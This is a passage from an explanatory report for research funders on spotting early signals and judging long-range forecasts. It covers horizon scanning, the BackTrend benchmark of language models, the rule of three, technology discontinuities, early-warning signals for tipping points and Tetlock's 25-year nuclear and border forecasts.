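They then scaled the result against the highest possible score. The squared term multiplies the scores along each two-step path and adds up the results. If *A* promotes *B* with a score of 2, and *B* promotes *C* with a score of 3, this path adds 6 to *A*'s influence on *C*. Two negative scores multiply to a positive one, which makes sense because holding back something that restricts *C* should help *C* grow.

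The signal that most influenced the others was decision-making that takes less and less account of scientific evidence, followed by philanthropy that undermines democratic values. Anxiety about the environment was the most influenced by the others, which is unsurprising, since almost any bad news on the list could make people more anxious.

The researchers checked the ranking with a bootstrap test, which redrew the data at random 10,000 times to see whether the result depended on a few scores. The test can show that a ranking is stable, but not that the influences are real. If all 24 panel members wrongly believe that one thing causes another, the mistake will appear in every redraw. Including indirect effects can make this worse, because one wrong score then affects every path that passes through it.

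It is too early to know whether any of the 20 signals will become important, and nobody has yet compared the panel's list with later events. For now, a funder could treat the influence scores as hypotheses to test. For example, researchers could study whether fossil-fuel subsidies rise faster in countries where governments have cut back their scientific advice.

### Searching by computer

Software can read far more than any panel. Wintle and colleagues distinguish *exploratory* scanning, which looks for issues nobody has listed yet, from *issue-centred* scanning, which collects further evidence on known issues. Issue-centred scanning is easier for software because someone can specify what to look for.

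Australia's International Biosecurity Intelligence System gathers news reports, scientific papers and social media posts about animal and plant diseases, and registered users promote the items that seem important. Its software once found a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Further intelligence showed that businesses ruined by the disease were selling their equipment abroad. People, not the software, had to recognise why this trade in second-hand oyster baskets mattered to Australia. The Australian government then required all used aquaculture equipment to be decontaminated on arrival.

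Exploratory searches of the scientific literature have used several methods. Suppose someone had wanted to detect research on microplastics while it was still obscure.

The simplest method is to count how many papers use a word each year and flag words whose use rises quickly from a low level. This works only if authors use the same word for the same thing, and a new field often has no settled name. Some authors might write "microplastics" and others "plastic fragments".

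Citation analysis avoids this problem by looking at which papers researchers cite together. If biologists who study turtles and engineers who study sewage start citing the same few papers, a new field may be forming even though their vocabularies differ. But it takes time for people to read a paper, write their own and publish it, so citations are a late signal.

A topic model is a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents. Analysts can then measure how much of each year's literature belongs to each group. Weak signals are small by definition, which makes them difficult to detect with a topic model because it may absorb very small topics into larger ones. More recent methods use *embeddings*, which represent each passage as a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. These methods can match "plastic fragments"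 with "microplastics" without a list of synonyms.

Large language models can also propose candidates in plain words. Some rely on what they learned in training, while others first retrieve relevant papers or search several times.

A field may grow because it is important or because a funder has announced a large grant programme, and none of the methods that measure growth separate the two causes. To find out which methods pick the right candidates, researchers need a list of early signals whose later history they know.

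### How BackTrend works

In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such a list for artificial intelligence research. They took 25 topics that were well established by 2024, such as large language models and explainable AI, from a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They then worked backwards to find the smaller research topics that came before, which they call *precursors*. They do not claim that a precursor caused the later topic to succeed.

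The researchers collected about 278,000 papers from 2019 to 2024. A language model read the abstracts from 2019 to 2023 and extracted up to two candidate weak signals from each, which were problems that few people had recognised or methods that few had adopted. One of the methods was to let a language model look up documents before it answers. The researchers used embeddings to merge candidates that meant nearly the same thing.

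They calculated each candidate's frequency, which is the share of the topic's papers each year that dealt with it. They left out survey articles, which mention many subjects briefly. A candidate then had to pass four tests, called gates.

| Gate | What the frequency had to do | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a rising exponential curve up to 2023 | Flat or falling candidates and single mentions |
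| 2 | Reach at least 1.2 times its earlier peak in 2024 | Candidates that never outgrew their early peak |
| 3 | Keep most of its gains up to 2023 | Short-lived fashions |
| 4 | Stay low before the rise began | Candidates that were already established |

In one invented example, a candidate whose frequency was 0.1 per cent in 2019 and 2020, then rose to 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5 per cent over the next four years, would pass. In another, a candidate that jumped to 1.2 per cent in 2021 and fell to 0.4 per cent by 2023 would fail the third gate. To pass that gate, a problem's frequency in 2023 had to be at least 80 per cent of its peak since the rise began, while a method had to keep at least 80 per cent of its frequency from each year to the next, ignoring years with one paper or none.

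The second gate compares two different quantities. For the years up to 2023, the researchers counted papers whose abstracts matched the candidate. For 2024, they counted papers that cited at least one of the candidate's early papers. The change was reasonable because research topics often get new names as they mature. But a candidate with many early papers has more chances to be cited, so some of the apparent growth in 2024 may come from the change of method.

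The gates let through 125 candidates. Two of the researchers then independently judged whether each one was relevant and supported by the evidence. They agreed fairly well, and after they resolved their differences, 66 signals remained. Nearly half of the candidates did not end up as separate signals on the final list, so a rising frequency was not enough to identify a precursor, even with the later data available.

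### How the language models scored

Zhou and colleagues gave seven AI systems the name of each mature topic and asked for at least ten weak signals from 2019 to 2023, with the most confident guesses first. Three of the systems were large language models working from memory, two retrieved papers first, and two could search repeatedly. A separate language model accepted a guess only if it named the same specific research topic as a signal on the list. Two human judges who repeated this check produced similar scores.

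The main score was F1, which combines precision with the hit rate, here the share of the listed signals that the system found:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

Suppose a system makes ten guesses when there are four signals to find, and one guess is correct. Its precision is 10 per cent, its hit rate is 25 per cent, and its F1 is about 14 per cent. F1 is always closer to the lower of the two figures, so a system cannot score well just by making hundreds of guesses.

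The best average F1 was 10.1 per cent, from DeepSeek-R1-0528, a language model that worked from memory. The other systems scored between 4.4 and 6.6 per cent. The design of the test makes these scores look worse than they are. Zhou and colleagues scored problems and methods separately for each topic, which gave 30 lists of signals to recover. Sixteen of these lists contain only one signal. A system that makes ten different guesses and finds that signal has a perfect hit rate but a precision of 10 per cent, so its F1 is only 18 per cent. Across all 30 lists, a system that found every signal while making ten different guesses for each list would average about 33 per cent, and the best system scored a little under a third of that.

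The second score, *coverage at ten*, is the share of the listed signals that appear among a system's first ten guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1-0528 again did best, at 18.5 per cent. On F1, every system did better with problems than with methods, but on coverage three of the seven did better with methods.

The scores of the three models that worked from memory may also be inflated. Zhou and colleagues told them to use only what people knew by the end of 2023, but their training data included later text, which may have revealed what became important. But the results apply only to these seven systems, and newer ones may do better.

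Zhou and colleagues sorted the mistakes of one model, GPT-5.4, into four main types. Suppose the signal to find were "microplastics in drinking water":

- *Topic drift* is a guess about a neighbouring problem, such as plastic bags harming turtles.
- *Granularity mismatch* is a guess at the wrong level of detail, such as water pollution.
- A *lexical near-miss* uses similar words for something different, such as plastic pipes for drinking water.
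- *Coverage failure* means finding one signal but missing the others on the same list.

A guess at the wrong level of detail matters to a funder because a topic as broad as "water pollution" covers thousands of projects and does not help anyone choose between them. The conservation scan's organisers ask for specific issues for much the same reason.

More evidence helped the systems only up to a point. One of the searching systems covered 6.6 per cent of the signals without any searches, 18.2 per cent with up to eight rounds of searching, and only 10.4 per cent with no limit on searching. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the systems' main difficulty is telling real precursors from similar topics, and that access to information is a smaller problem. Wohlstetter reached a similar conclusion about American intelligence before Pearl Harbor.

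### False alarms and topics that failed

A guess that is not on the BackTrend list may still be reasonable. Zhou and colleagues sampled 100 such guesses and asked two people who had not seen the list whether each was a defensible weak signal for its period. One accepted 57 per cent and the other 49 per cent. The list may therefore be incomplete, and F1 may understate the systems' performance. But "defensible" is an easier standard to meet than the four gates. Many ideas that were defensible in 2021 had probably faded by 2024, and a funder who had backed them would count them as false positives.

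The test cannot show how often a system would raise false alarms in real use, because it began by selecting topics that had succeeded and the systems were told what those topics were. Someone who had asked in 2023 for the early signs behind "large language models" would already have known the most valuable part of the answer. A real scanner has a long list of obscure topics and has to predict which will grow before the outcome is clear.

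Measuring a false-positive rate requires a set of candidates that turned out to be unimportant, and BackTrend's scoring includes no such set. Its precision figures cannot substitute for this rate, because they depend on how complete the list is and every question concerns a topic that became established.

The way Zhou and colleagues handled empty lists adds to the problem. They found no valid signals for seven of the 25 topics, and signals of only one type for some others. They left the empty lists out of the scoring because F1 is undefined when there is nothing to find. The right answer in these cases was to name no signals, yet a system that confidently offered ten guesses for each lost no points.

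To test for false alarms, researchers could take all the candidates that were growing in, say, 2021, ask a system or a panel of experts to pick the ones that would still be growing in 2024, and count both the wrong picks and the misses. Zhou and colleagues already have much of the material for this, because their gates discarded the candidates that rose for a year or two and then faded.

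## What can be inferred when evidence is missing or past trends break?

Finding no sign of a problem is evidence against it only if the search would probably have detected it. A run of trials without an accident limits how common accidents can be, as long as conditions stay the same. When conditions change, the old record is much less useful. Researchers can then study how often similar trends have broken before, or look for signs that a system is about to change. Both methods can mislead if researchers study only cases where something dramatic happened.

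### When silence counts as evidence

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new pesticide is killing river insects. If it is, there is a 60 per cent chance that the national river survey would have recorded a decline by now. If it isn't, there is still a 5 per cent chance of a misleading decline, perhaps because of a cold spring. The survey has recorded no decline. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

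P(harm given no decline) = (0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%

Here 0.40 is the chance that the survey would miss a real harm, and 0.95 is the chance that it would record no decline if the pesticide were harmless. Recording no decline roughly halves the probability of harm, while recording one would have raised it to 75 per cent. Finding no decline is the weaker evidence in this case because the survey often misses real harms but rarely gives a false alarm.

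If nobody has surveyed the rivers, the chance of there being no recorded decline is 1 whether or not the pesticide is harmful, so the probability of harm stays at 20 per cent. Funders often don't know whether anyone has looked. If there is an even chance that the survey covered the affected rivers, the probability falls only to about 15 per cent. A phone call to the survey office would settle whether it should be 9.5 or 20 per cent.

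Coverage matters in the same way when people report events themselves. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99 per cent of residents say they have had no burglary with one where only 10 per cent have answered. If people answer truthfully, the first result is much better evidence that burglary is rare.

A second year with no sign of harm would lower the probability of harm from 9.5 to about 4 per cent, if the two years' survey errors are independent. But if the survey's nets are too coarse to catch the affected insects, ten such years are no more informative than one.

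In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the view that missing evidence counts against a hypothesis only when researchers would strongly expect to find some. Scientists who study the distant past seldom have that expectation, because so little survives, yet they still argue from what is missing. Brewer thinks they are justified because arguing this way gives them a framework for investigating related assumptions, such as whether the evidence would have survived.

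Bayes' rule can handle a sign that was only weakly expected. If the sign had a 10 per cent chance of appearing when the harm was real, and a 1 per cent chance otherwise, its absence would lower a 20 per cent probability of harm to about 18.5 per cent. The change is small, and Brewer's account better explains why a researcher would mention the absence at all. The missing sign gives a funder reason to ask where it should have appeared and whether anyone could have seen it there.

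The calculation also assumes that the funder knows how often misleading signs appear. People searching for life beyond Earth usually don't know this, because some unknown process might produce the same signs as life. *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (2026) works out what such a search can show if the share of places with life and the rate of misleading signs could each be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. If every result is positive, life everywhere and misleading signs everywhere explain the results equally well. A negative result is less ambiguous, because it requires both life and misleading signs to be absent.

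The paper concludes that in these extreme cases, where all the results agree, it is about a thousand times harder to establish that something exists than that it doesn't. Under its assumptions, strong evidence requires about 9 negative results or about 12,000 positive ones, where "strong" means that the results are at least ten times more probable under one hypothesis than the other. The comparison depends heavily on those assumptions, which make an unbroken run of negatives very unlikely from the start, and the paper accepts this as a legitimate concern. An easier option for the funder of the river study is to measure the rate of misleading declines in rivers where no farmer uses the pesticide.

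### The rule of three

Sometimes the question is how often something happens, and it hasn't happened yet. If an event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials in a row without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The *rule of three* finds the value of *p* that would make this chance 5 per cent:

95% upper bound on *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. After 30 clean trials, the bound is about 10 per cent. An event that happened in one trial in ten would still be absent from all 30 about 4 per cent of the time.

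*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or even no complications in their keyhole operations. It advised using the rule for more than 30 patients, because the approximation is poor for small numbers. After ten operations without a complication, the rule gives an upper limit of 30 per cent for the risk, while the exact limit is 26 per cent.

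The rule of three gives an upper bound on risk, and treating that bound as a best estimate can cause mistakes. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new substance that radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old one caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, or 0.15 per cent. None of the first 167 patients given the new one had a reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound on its risk at 1.8 per cent, twelve times the risk of the old substance. But if the new substance were exactly as risky as the old one, there would be about a 78 per cent chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so the data barely distinguish the two substances.

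Winkler and colleagues prefer to start from what doctors already know. They took the old risk as their first estimate and assumed a 95 per cent chance that the new risk was below 0.75 per cent. After the 167 patients, their upper bound was 0.11 per cent. That is reassuringly low for so little data, largely because the starting assumptions put most of the weight on risks very close to zero. Supposedly neutral assumptions don't solve this problem, because the ones statisticians commonly use give upper bounds ranging from almost zero to 24 per cent after ten trials with no events.

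A cautious estimate of one number can also make another estimate less cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. If the test's false-positive rate were zero, she would certainly have had it. With the rule of three's upper bound on the false-positive rate, the probability falls below 2 per cent. Winkler and colleagues used expert advice to estimate the rate at 1 in 14,000, which gives a probability of 5.3 per cent, so the cautious upper bound understated the chance that she was ill.

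Combining several upper bounds compounds their pessimism, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. Suppose two independent safety valves have each passed 30 tests. Multiplying the upper bounds on their failure rates gives a 1 per cent chance that both fail, but this assumes that both rates are at their upper bounds.

### What a clean record leaves out

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that the event is equally likely in each, and that someone would have noticed the event if it had happened. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug had no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A six-week clinical trial can't reveal a cancer that takes ten years to develop, however many patients take part.

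When conditions change, less of the past record can be used to estimate current risk. For example, a valley might have had no outbreak of a certain poultry disease in 30 years. If the risk was the same every year, the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 10 per cent a year. But if farmers doubled the size of their flocks five years ago, only the last five years reflect current conditions, and the exact upper bound from five years without an outbreak is 45 per cent.

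Trials that share a cause also provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. Thirty healthy farms that buy chicks from the same hatchery may amount to little more than one trial of the hatchery. A funder who reads that a technology has never failed should therefore ask how many independent tests it has had under the conditions people now expect.

### How often do technology trends jump?

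Funders who know that conditions might change still need some idea of how often they do. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, examined past technologies to judge whether progress in AI might jump suddenly. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump, or *discontinuity*, by how many years ahead of the past trend a development arrived. Suppose a machine's output has been growing by 2 units a year and reaches 600. Five years later, a new design produces 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

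AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends. AI Impacts counted jumps equal to at least 10 years of progress at the previous rate and called those of 100 years or more *large*. A researcher also judged whether each jump was *robust*, meaning a clear break from an established trend. If the earlier data points are few and scattered, a new record far from them may show only that nobody knew what the trend was.

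| | All jumps | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

Ten events caused the 14 large, robust jumps, because one event can affect several trends. The events include the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Such jumps occurred about once per thousand years of a trend's history, but on average they accounted for 14 per cent of a trend's total progress.

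The 32 per cent is not a base rate for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for sudden progress. They asked the public for examples, offered a bounty for them, and searched online for graphs with abrupt changes. They received about ninety suggestions and examined the ones they could find data for. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound.

Nuño Sempere, who had also collected examples of jumps, tried to avoid this bias in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list not compiled with jumps in mind, and judged that 12 of them, or 24 per cent, had seen a big one. He guessed that a closer study would confirm a third of these as large and robust, or 8 per cent of the 50. In the comments, a member of AI Impacts noted that the group had investigated eight of the same technologies and found large, robust jumps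 in three. That is close to Sempere's guess of a third, but it rests on only eight technologies. His sample is better for estimating a base rate, but his judgements are rougher because he mostly relied on each technology's Wikipedia entry.

The size of a jump also depends on what people measure and which past trend they compare it with. The 1858 telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message. This was a huge advance for short messages, but a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the same year, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) estimates that it was about 400 years ahead of a trend of steady or exponential growth. But naval ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

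Jumps in a trend don't always coincide with important changes. The *Great Eastern* was a jump in ship size but lost money for years, while penicillin caused no jump in the trend for American syphilis deaths, which were already falling. A reader of Sempere's post raised the related objection that a graph may look smooth to the few specialists who follow it while everyone else is taken by surprise. A funder should probably care more about whether the people affected could have prepared than about whether the trend jumped.

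Some jumps were easier to foresee than the broken trend suggests. The first aeroplanes were about as fast as ocean liners, but they could fly only a few hundred feet. Their speed and range improved over the next 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. In 1919, when an aeroplane could fly the 1,600 miles without stopping, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Someone who plotted the progress of aeroplanes as well as ships could have seen this jump coming, though plotting ships alone would have given no warning. Intercontinental missiles later broke the record for aeroplanes in much the same way.

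Searching for rival technologies held back by a single threshold therefore seems a sensible way to find candidates. It will also find technologies that never reach the threshold, and we can't tell from this history how many.

A jump is weak evidence about whether the old trend will resume or the new pace will last. Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 superconductor and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace describes this link as a quick observation that needs checking. There are also clear exceptions, where a jump was not followed by faster progress. After the Egyptians built their tallest pyramid, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

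### Warnings before a tipping point

Lakes, fisheries and climates can also change abruptly, sometimes after years of little apparent change. In the simplest case, a pressure grows slowly until it passes a threshold, known as a *tipping point*, and the system shifts to a different state. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) argue that many such systems should behave alike as they approach the threshold, whatever they are made of.

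When fishing boats take only a small catch from a fish stock, the stock recovers quickly from a bad winter. If the catch grows a little each year and approaches the most the stock can bear, births barely keep up with losses and recovery takes longer. This slower recovery, called *critical slowing down*, begins well before the catch reaches that limit, even if the average number of fish has hardly changed.

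Researchers can measure recovery directly by disturbing a system slightly and timing its return. This is impractical for most natural systems, but weather and other accidents disturb them all the time, so slow recovery should also show up in ordinary records. Scheffer and colleagues use a simple model to explain how:

next deviation = *a* × current deviation + new shock

A deviation is the distance from the normal level, and *a* is the share of it that remains at the next measurement. When recovery is slow, *a* is close to 1. Each measurement then resembles the one before, which statisticians call high *autocorrelation*. The measurements also vary more, because old shocks haven't faded when new ones arrive. If the shocks have variance *s*²:

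variance of the deviations = *s*² / (1 − *a*²)

When *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, even though the shocks are no bigger. At 0.99, the variance is nearly forty times its value at 0.5. In a more realistic simulation of a harvested population, Scheffer and colleagues found that heavier harvesting raised the correlation between successive measurements from 0.76 to 0.90 and made the standard deviation nearly six times as large.

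*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) tested warning signals on a whole lake. Researchers added top predators over three years to destabilise the lake's food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. The signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. This is good evidence that the signals can work, but the researchers already knew which lake was under pressure, and why.

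### Why studying only collapses produces false alarms

Most tipping points are too large or slow for experiments, so researchers often look back at systems that collapsed and check whether warning signals came first. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this to a mistake in a Californian criminal trial. A mathematics instructor testified that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description. The defendant matched, and the court convicted him. But in a city of millions, several people might match, and most of them would be innocent. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968.

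Similarly, a stable population is very unlikely to collapse by chance in any given year, but a researcher who collects only collapses may collect many such cases. To study these cases, Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations that would die out if their numbers fell too low. They kept conditions constant, so no population was approaching a tipping point that the signals could detect. Given enough time, 266 of the populations still collapsed.

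They then measured variance and autocorrelation in a moving window over the period just before each collapse, and tested each for an upward trend. Strong upward trends were more common in the collapsed populations than in the simulations as a whole. A population that dies out by chance has to drift far from its normal size in a short time. The drift makes successive counts similar and spreads the counts out, the same pattern that critical slowing down produces.

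Boettiger and Hastings argue that when the signal appeared, the population was still more likely to return to normal than to keep falling. The fact that these populations did collapse therefore doesn't show that the signals were right. In a follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), they found that any unusually large chance deviation can produce the pattern, including one that ends in recovery.

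The lakes that didn't collapse matter for the same reason as the issues that a horizon scan rejects. Suppose variance rose before 15 of 20 collapses, but also in 294 of 980 lakes that didn't collapse. A manager who acted whenever variance rose would be right only about one time in twenty, even though the signal preceded 75 per cent of collapses.

Boettiger and Hastings also fitted each record to a mathematical model of a population approaching a tipping point. This method gave no false alarms in the 266 cases, apparently because it tests for a more specific pattern than a rise in variance. They caution that the same bias can still affect it. Experiments with many copies of a system avoid this bias because researchers can count the copies that survive as well as those that collapse.

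### How the signals perform now

Later work has found other weaknesses in early warning signals. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies whole classes of systems that always show the signals but never have a tipping point. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) finds the opposite error in fairly simple ecological models, which can collapse without the usual signals. Researchers need detailed knowledge of how a system approaches its threshold to know whether to expect a warning, and the paper notes that people often get this knowledge only after the collapse.

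Early warning signals have had mixed results at best outside the laboratory. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) concluded, as their title states, that "Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data", even though lakes had supplied some of the theory's best evidence. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* reports that prices became more variable before every known stock-market crash it examined, but also that no crash followed seven other strong rises in variability. Since there was no critical slowing down, the rising variability must have had some other cause, and it did not indicate when a crash would come.

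Finding no signal can be just as hard to interpret. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* looked for the signals in two threatened bird species and found none. It is unclear how reassuring this is, because nobody knows how often the signals appear before a wild population crashes. Without that figure, researchers can't use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of a crash when no signal is found. Managers also have no agreed threshold for a worrying rise in variance.

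The theory of critical slowing down still looks sound for systems that are approaching this kind of threshold. But those systems are hard to recognise from a rise in variance or autocorrelation alone, since chance and other processes can produce the same rise. The signals are most useful where researchers have independent reasons to suspect a tipping point, such as in a fishery whose catch has been growing for years. Even there, a rise is a better reason to study the fishery than to close it. One useful study would halt fishing in a small area and compare the stock's recovery rate there with the rate in a similar, lightly fished area.

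## How far ahead can experts predict what will matter?

Experts can sometimes predict events 25 years ahead much better than chance, but few studies have tested this properly. The best results concern slow changes that people already knew to watch for. In one study, specialists in nuclear weapons were good at predicting which countries would test a bomb, but specialists in territorial disputes were no better than other well-educated people at predicting which borders would change. Even three-year forecasts can be badly wrong when a field speeds up, as artificial intelligence did after 2022.

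### Why old forecasts teach so little

Arguments about long-range forecasting mostly rely on anecdotes about old predictions that look prescient or that failed badly. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for better evidence on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose decisions depend on such forecasts. He searched for past exercises that looked at least ten years ahead, and commissioned a new study of them. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

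Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is much more useful, because anyone can compare it with the actual figure of about 370. Some precise forecasts were hard to check too. To judge a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000, the researchers had to choose between two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 or over.

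Most forecasters did not say how confident they were, so nobody can judge their *calibration*, or how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50 per cent chance, but overconfident if they gave each one 90 per cent.

The forecasts also usually had no baseline for comparison. Someone who predicts that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years will almost certainly be right, but this shows no skill. To measure skill, researchers need to know how well a simple method, such as extending the past trend or polling educated people, would have done on the same questions. Muehlhauser also found that nobody connected with the best-known exercises seemed to have gone back to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate.

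He included his own organisation in this criticism. Its staff wrote forecasts quickly, and often imprecisely, because the factors that matter most to a grant are hard to put into exact words. Any research funder has to trade off asking about what matters against asking questions that can be scored. For example, a funder may want to know whether a river contaminant will matter by 2045, but nobody could score a forecast of that. It would be easy to score a forecast of whether at least three countries will set a legal limit for the contaminant by then, but it could do serious harm even if fewer than three do.

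### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The American psychologist Philip Tetlock had been collecting forecasts that avoid most of these problems. People often cite his early results as evidence that the accuracy of expert predictions declines towards chance after about five years. Muehlhauser noted that the decline was smaller than he had expected, and that hardly any of the forecasts for ten years or more had come due. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored some of the 25-year forecasts after the last of them came due in 2022.

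Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each group estimated the probability that each of 21 possible nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries, would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a region would break away from a country or a border between countries would move.

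Tetlock and colleagues left out countries such as Iceland because they were obviously unlikely to build a bomb. Three countries on the lists later declared themselves nuclear powers: India and Pakistan after tests in 1998, and North Korea after a test in 2006. Two of them were on both lists, so the answer to 5 of the 42 questions, or 12 per cent, turned out to be yes within 25 years. For the questions about borders, the figure was 9 out of 40, or 23 per cent.

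Fifteen of the participants counted as specialists in nuclear weapons, and nine as specialists in borders and secession. The others were highly educated generalists. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply by Tetlock and colleagues to three commentators, gives the average 25-year forecast for each country. These are some of them:

| Country | Specialists | Generalists | Declared nuclear power by the deadline? |
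|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |

### What the area under the curve measures

Anyone using these forecasts must decide how high a probability has to be before they act on it. A low threshold catches more of the real events but raises more false alarms. A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the hit rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises it in one number, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect forecaster.

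The AUC is also the probability that a forecaster gave a higher chance to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counting as half. For example, a forecaster might give 70 and 30 per cent to two countries that later tested a bomb, and 40, 10 and 0 per cent to three that didn't. The forecaster put five of the six possible pairs in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

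For nuclear weapons, the specialists' AUC was 0.98 at 5 years and 0.97 at 25 years, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. Borders were harder to predict. The AUC fell from 0.86 at 5 years to 0.75 at 25 years, and specialists had no clear advantage.

An AUC of 0.97 is impressive, but it depends only on the order of the forecasts. If a forecaster halved every probability, the AUC would stay the same, even if the forecasts were now far too low. It doesn't measure precision either. Tetlock and colleagues note that someone who acted whenever a specialist's five-year forecast reached 30 per cent would have had a hit rate of 82 per cent and a false-positive rate of only 4 per cent. But only one country, Pakistan, declared itself a nuclear power within five years of a forecast, so the 82 per cent means that 9 of 11 specialists gave Pakistan at least a 30 per cent chance. Because there were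 so many more non-events, the 4 per cent comes to about 11 false alarms, which is more than half of all the alarms.

The *Brier score* measures the probabilities themselves. For each forecast it is:

Brier score = (*f* − *x*)²

Here *f* is the stated probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists averaged 0.05 and the generalists 0.08. Someone who gave every country the true base rate of 12 per cent would have scored 0.10, though nobody could have known that rate in 1988. On borders, specialists and generalists both scored 0.15, compared with 0.17 for the base rate.

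### Did the specialists cry wolf?

Specialists may have a reason to exaggerate danger, since it makes their subject seem more important. Tetlock and colleagues expected this to erode the specialists' advantage. They tested it by measuring the share of forecasts above 50 per cent that proved wrong. They call this share a false-positive rate, but it is one minus the precision. The hit rate and the usual false-positive rate can also be calculated from their counts, with the three time periods combined and forecasts of exactly 50 per cent left out.

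| | Precision | Hit rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 77% | 74% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 55% | 41% | 2.2% |
| Borders, specialists | 76% | 37% | 1.8% |
| Borders, generalists | 73% | 34% | 2.0% |

All four groups gave high probabilities to about 2 per cent of the things that didn't happen. The nuclear specialists stood out because they also gave high probabilities to far more of the things that did, so they were not simply raising false alarms. On borders, the bigger problem was failing to predict changes that happened. A funder who studied only the disputes that border specialists thought would probably end in change would have missed nearly two-thirds of the changes.

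### Why nuclear weapons were easier to predict

One of the commentators, Daniel Treisman, suggested that expertise helps most when the causes of an event are regular enough for specialists to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. Building a bomb takes a known series of steps, and a few questions probably cover most of what the specialists knew: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether its government believes its survival is threatened, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions and aid could change its mind. Borders, by contrast, change in many different ways, so someone who studies secession in Nigeria may know little about Georgia.

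Another commentator, Etel Solingen, proposed that generalists assumed any threatened country able to build a bomb would eventually do so, and that they overlooked domestic politics and foreign pressure. The country averages fit this fairly well, because generalists gave higher probabilities to Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. But they also gave lower probabilities to the three countries that did become nuclear powers. Generalists would produce the same pattern if they were just less sure about every country and kept their estimates closer to the middle of the scale.

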